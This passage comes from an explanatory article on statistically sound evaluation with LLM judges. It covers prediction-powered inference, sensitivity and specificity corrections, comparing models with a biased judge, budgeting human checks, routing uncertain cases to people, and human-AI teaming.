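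The limit is a problem for testing the newest models, because they may be better than any available judge. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with two benchmarks, the possible savings were nearly always below half. The clear exception was when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 and the other judges are old, but the same limit applies to a newer judge when it tests a model as good as itself. Larger savings are possible if judging is much easier than the task, for example when a program only has to check whether a reply contains hidden text.

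The theorem also applies to crowd workers who stand in for experts. If the workers' majority vote is less accurate than the model they are checking, their answers can replace at most half of the expert labels.

### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They use the test's sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. For an automated judge, these are the share of failures it flags and the share of acceptable outputs it passes. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978:

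failure rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The noisy judge has a sensitivity of 25/30, or 83.3%, and a specificity of 450/470, or 95.7%. The formula corrects the judge's 9% to 6%, the same estimate as before. But the standard error is 1.27 points, by the formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), so the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

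| Method | Standard error with the noisy judge | Standard error with the accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| PPI++ | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 1.27 | 0.54 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that the last three methods rank in this order when the samples are large and the judge is imperfect but better than chance. The sensitivity method does especially badly with weak judges because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to 0 for a judge that is barely better than guessing. In simulations where sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, its margins of error were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

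Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used a tenth of the human votes to correct the judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2. The 90% confidence interval for a model's win rate was 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the correction based on sensitivity and specificity. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given an interval about 25 points wide, so the judges do not seem to have reduced the number of human votes needed. Using the judges without correction was worse still, because in some comparisons the interval missed the true win rate in all 1,000 trials.

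Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of seven AI judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, improved on human judgements alone for Chatbot Arena with the sensitivity method. GPT-4.1 mini did improve on them for another benchmark, AlpacaEval. People's preferences between two responses are partly a matter of taste, so AI judges may do better on questions with clearer answers.

The sensitivity method's one advantage is that it still works if the failure rate changes. Suppose an update doubles the chatbot's failure rate to 12%, and the developer reuses the old human sample. The noisy judge would now flag 13.7% of replies. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the old bias of 3 points and give 10.7%, while the sensitivity method would correctly give 12%. This assumes that the judge is as good at recognising the new version's failures as the old one's, which the developer can check only with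 new human labels.

The sensitivity method fails when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. In that case, the sensitivity formula gives a defect rate of zero or less. Prediction-powered inference would still count such defects, because when the judge flags nothing, its estimate is the defect rate that people find in their random sample.

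False alarms can distort an automated count when the thing being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier with a specificity of 96.8% to count similar pairs of items in reviews of scientific papers. It would flag about 3.2% of pairs even if none were similar, so the researchers set the corrected rate of similar pairs to zero whenever the classifier flagged a smaller share than that.

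### Comparing two models

A biased judge may favour the worse of two models, though it would do little harm to the comparison if it favoured both equally. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can favour the worse model when it marks models against its own answers. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Both models get the same 80 right, but model A gets 5 more right and model B gets 10 more. The judge marks these extra answers as wrong and the models' mistakes as right, because the mistakes match its own answers. It therefore gives A 95 points and B 90, although B is better.

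Correcting the scores does not always solve the problem. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small language models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
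| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One sensitivity and specificity for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, with human labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error much worse because the judge performed close to chance on Gemma's answers but noticeably better on Qwen's. PPI++ at least identified the better model, although it overstated its lead. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically equal and the judge's quality did not clearly differ between them, but the shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind.

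Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, and weakening the conclusion if they are low or differ a lot between models. Switching to whichever correction gives the most welcome answer does not solve the problem. Separate human labels for each model are safer but double the cost of labelling, which removes much of the reason for using a judge.

### Choosing which outputs people should check

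When people check a random sample of outputs, they waste some effort on ones that the automated judge almost certainly scores correctly. They can instead concentrate on outputs that the judge probably scores wrongly, as long as the developer corrects for the uneven selection, as Oikarinen and colleagues did when they chose images for checking neuron descriptions.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how much people should check for a given budget. If everything has the same chance of selection, the best share is:

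share checked by people = √(cost ratio × *d* / (*v* − *d*))

The cost ratio is the price of an automatic score divided by the price of a human one. For yes-or-no scores, *d* is how often the judge and people disagree, and *v* is the variance of the human scores. Suppose a human score costs $1 and an automatic one costs 1 cent. In the chatbot example, *v* is 0.0564. The noisy judge has a *d* of 0.05, so people should check about 28% of the replies. The accurate judge has a *d* of 0.01, so they should check about 5%. If *d* is close to or greater than *v*, people should score everything.

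When some outputs are harder to judge than others, the chance of a human check should rise with the automated judge's expected error, and people should check all of the most doubtful outputs. The developer therefore has to predict where the judge will be wrong. Before anyone has checked the judge's work, the developer has little evidence for this prediction, and the judge's own uncertainty estimates may be poor.

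An LLM judge can be uncertain about a reply because it cannot predict what people would think or because people themselves disagree. More human labels reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, built a statistical model to separate the two and tested how well it predicted the split in people's answers on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. When only a tenth of the pairs were labelled, choosing those with the most uncertainty of the first kind removed 83% more error than choosing those with the most total uncertainty. But picking the pairs with the fewest labels so far did about as well, so a developer may not need the more complicated method.

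Lail also asked the judge, a version of GPT-5.6, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. In one test, the judge predicted the rolls of 500 loaded three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 when the description contained no information about the die and 15 when the description allowed it to predict the rolls almost perfectly. A developer who sent people the cases with the lowest stated confidence would have done no better than by choosing cases at random.

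### Sending uncertain cases to people

Correcting an estimated failure rate doesn't fix any individual answer. To prevent mistakes, a system can answer only when it is confident and pass the other cases to a person. Andersen and Maalej call this "active moderation" and give the example of an online forum where software handles the clear cases and people decide the difficult ones.

How confident the system should be depends on the cost of a mistake. Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *The Science of Rejection*, give a simple rule. Count a correct automatic answer as a gain of 1, passing the case to a person as a loss of 1, and a wrong automatic answer as a loss of *K*. If the probability that the system is right is *c*, answering is worth *c* − *K*(1 − *c*) on average. This is better than losing 1 whenever:

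*c* > (*K* − 1) / (*K* + 1)

If a mistake costs nine times as much as asking a person, the system should answer when its confidence is above 80%. If a mistake costs 99 times as much, the threshold rises to 98%. So even a system that is usually wrong can be useful if its confidence reliably shows which answers are right, because people can handle the rest. Sayin and colleagues therefore want developers to measure the cost of the whole process, including the human work, instead of concentrating on the model's accuracy.

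The rule works only if the system's confidence is calibrated, which means that, for example, it is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. Small errors in confidence often do no harm. If the threshold is 80% and the system has an 85% chance of getting a case right, it should answer whether it reports 85% or 99.9%. Errors are dangerous when the system's confidence is above the threshold but should be far below it, as happens with unknown unknowns.

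Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 photographs of pets, with *K* at 9 and the threshold at 80%. It labels 800 and passes 200 to people. Its average confidence on the 800 is 95%, so the developer expects 40 mistakes and a total value of 760 − 9 × 40 − 200 = 200. Having people sort every photograph would be worth −1,000. But if the 800 also include 80 white dogs that the classifier unexpectedly labels as cats with 99% confidence, it makes 120 mistakes and the value falls to 680 − 9 × 120 − 200 = −600. Raising the threshold to 95% would send more photographs to people but none of these white dogs, because the classifier's confidence in their labels is above the new threshold.

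Calibration doesn't necessarily prevent mistakes from being concentrated in one group. If a classifier has 95% confidence in each of 1,000 predictions and 50 are wrong, it is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level, even if all 50 mistakes involve white dogs and the classifier therefore serves their owners badly.

Low confidence therefore cannot be the only reason for rejecting a case. Sayin and colleagues propose building a separate "rejector" from people's reports and descriptions of failures. If workers have found that the classifier confuses white dogs with cats, for instance, the rejector could send every image of a white animal to a person. Attenberg and colleagues similarly trained a model to recognise the web pages on which their classifier was likely to fail. Sayin and colleagues' position paper contains no experiments, so it does not show how many failures a rejector would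 catch or how many correct answers it would needlessly reject. A rejector can recognise only the kinds of failure that somebody has already found, so the developer should also have people check a random sample of the accepted answers.

Routing can still improve results on average. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied people and an AI checking facts in AI-written text. Using the AI's rating when the AI was confident and a person's rating otherwise was more accurate than using either alone.

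### Judging with an AI's help

Giving people an AI assistant saves less labour than routing because, as Andersen and Maalej point out, a person still has to decide every case. The hope is that the person and the AI will make different mistakes and that the person will notice the AI's.

Suppose a worker and an AI each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 64% of the questions, both are wrong on 4%, and they disagree on 32%. A worker who always knew which answer to trust when they disagreed would get 96% right, while one who tossed a coin would get 80%, no better than either alone.

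In practice, people often choose badly. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, analysed 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The pair tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. These are two of the experiments they discuss:

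| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A likely explanation is that people who know a subject well can tell when the AI is wrong about it. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews overrule good advice and accept bad advice because they can't tell the two apart. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so if this pattern holds, it would be harder for a person and an AI together to beat the AI alone.

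An AI critic, a model that points out possible mistakes in another model's output, can make the worker's job easier. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained one to review code. It caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

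The AI can also supply evidence that a person cannot easily find. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), people answered questions about a story they were not allowed to read. Two language models that had read the story argued for different answers and could support them with quotations that a program had checked against the text. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

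In the study by Jain and colleagues, people relied too heavily on the AI assistant when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had collected. A requester who asks crowd workers to check a chatbot's claims could therefore show them the relevant passages an AI found, but not its conclusion.

Another option is to have workers answer before they see the AI's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that designs that made people think for themselves reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so asking workers which design they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

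Over-reliance is especially harmful when people score the sample used to correct an automated judge. Suppose the people scoring the 500 chatbot replies can see the noisy judge's verdicts, and they wrongly agree with it on 10 of its 20 false alarms and 2 of the 5 failures it missed. They would report 38 failures instead of 30 and disagree with the judge on only 13 replies. The estimated failure rate would rise from 6% to 7.6% while its standard error fell from 1.03 to 0.77 percentage points, so the estimate would look more precise but be less accurate. The people who score this sample should therefore not see the judge's verdicts, and the requester must make sure they don't get their answers from a similar model.
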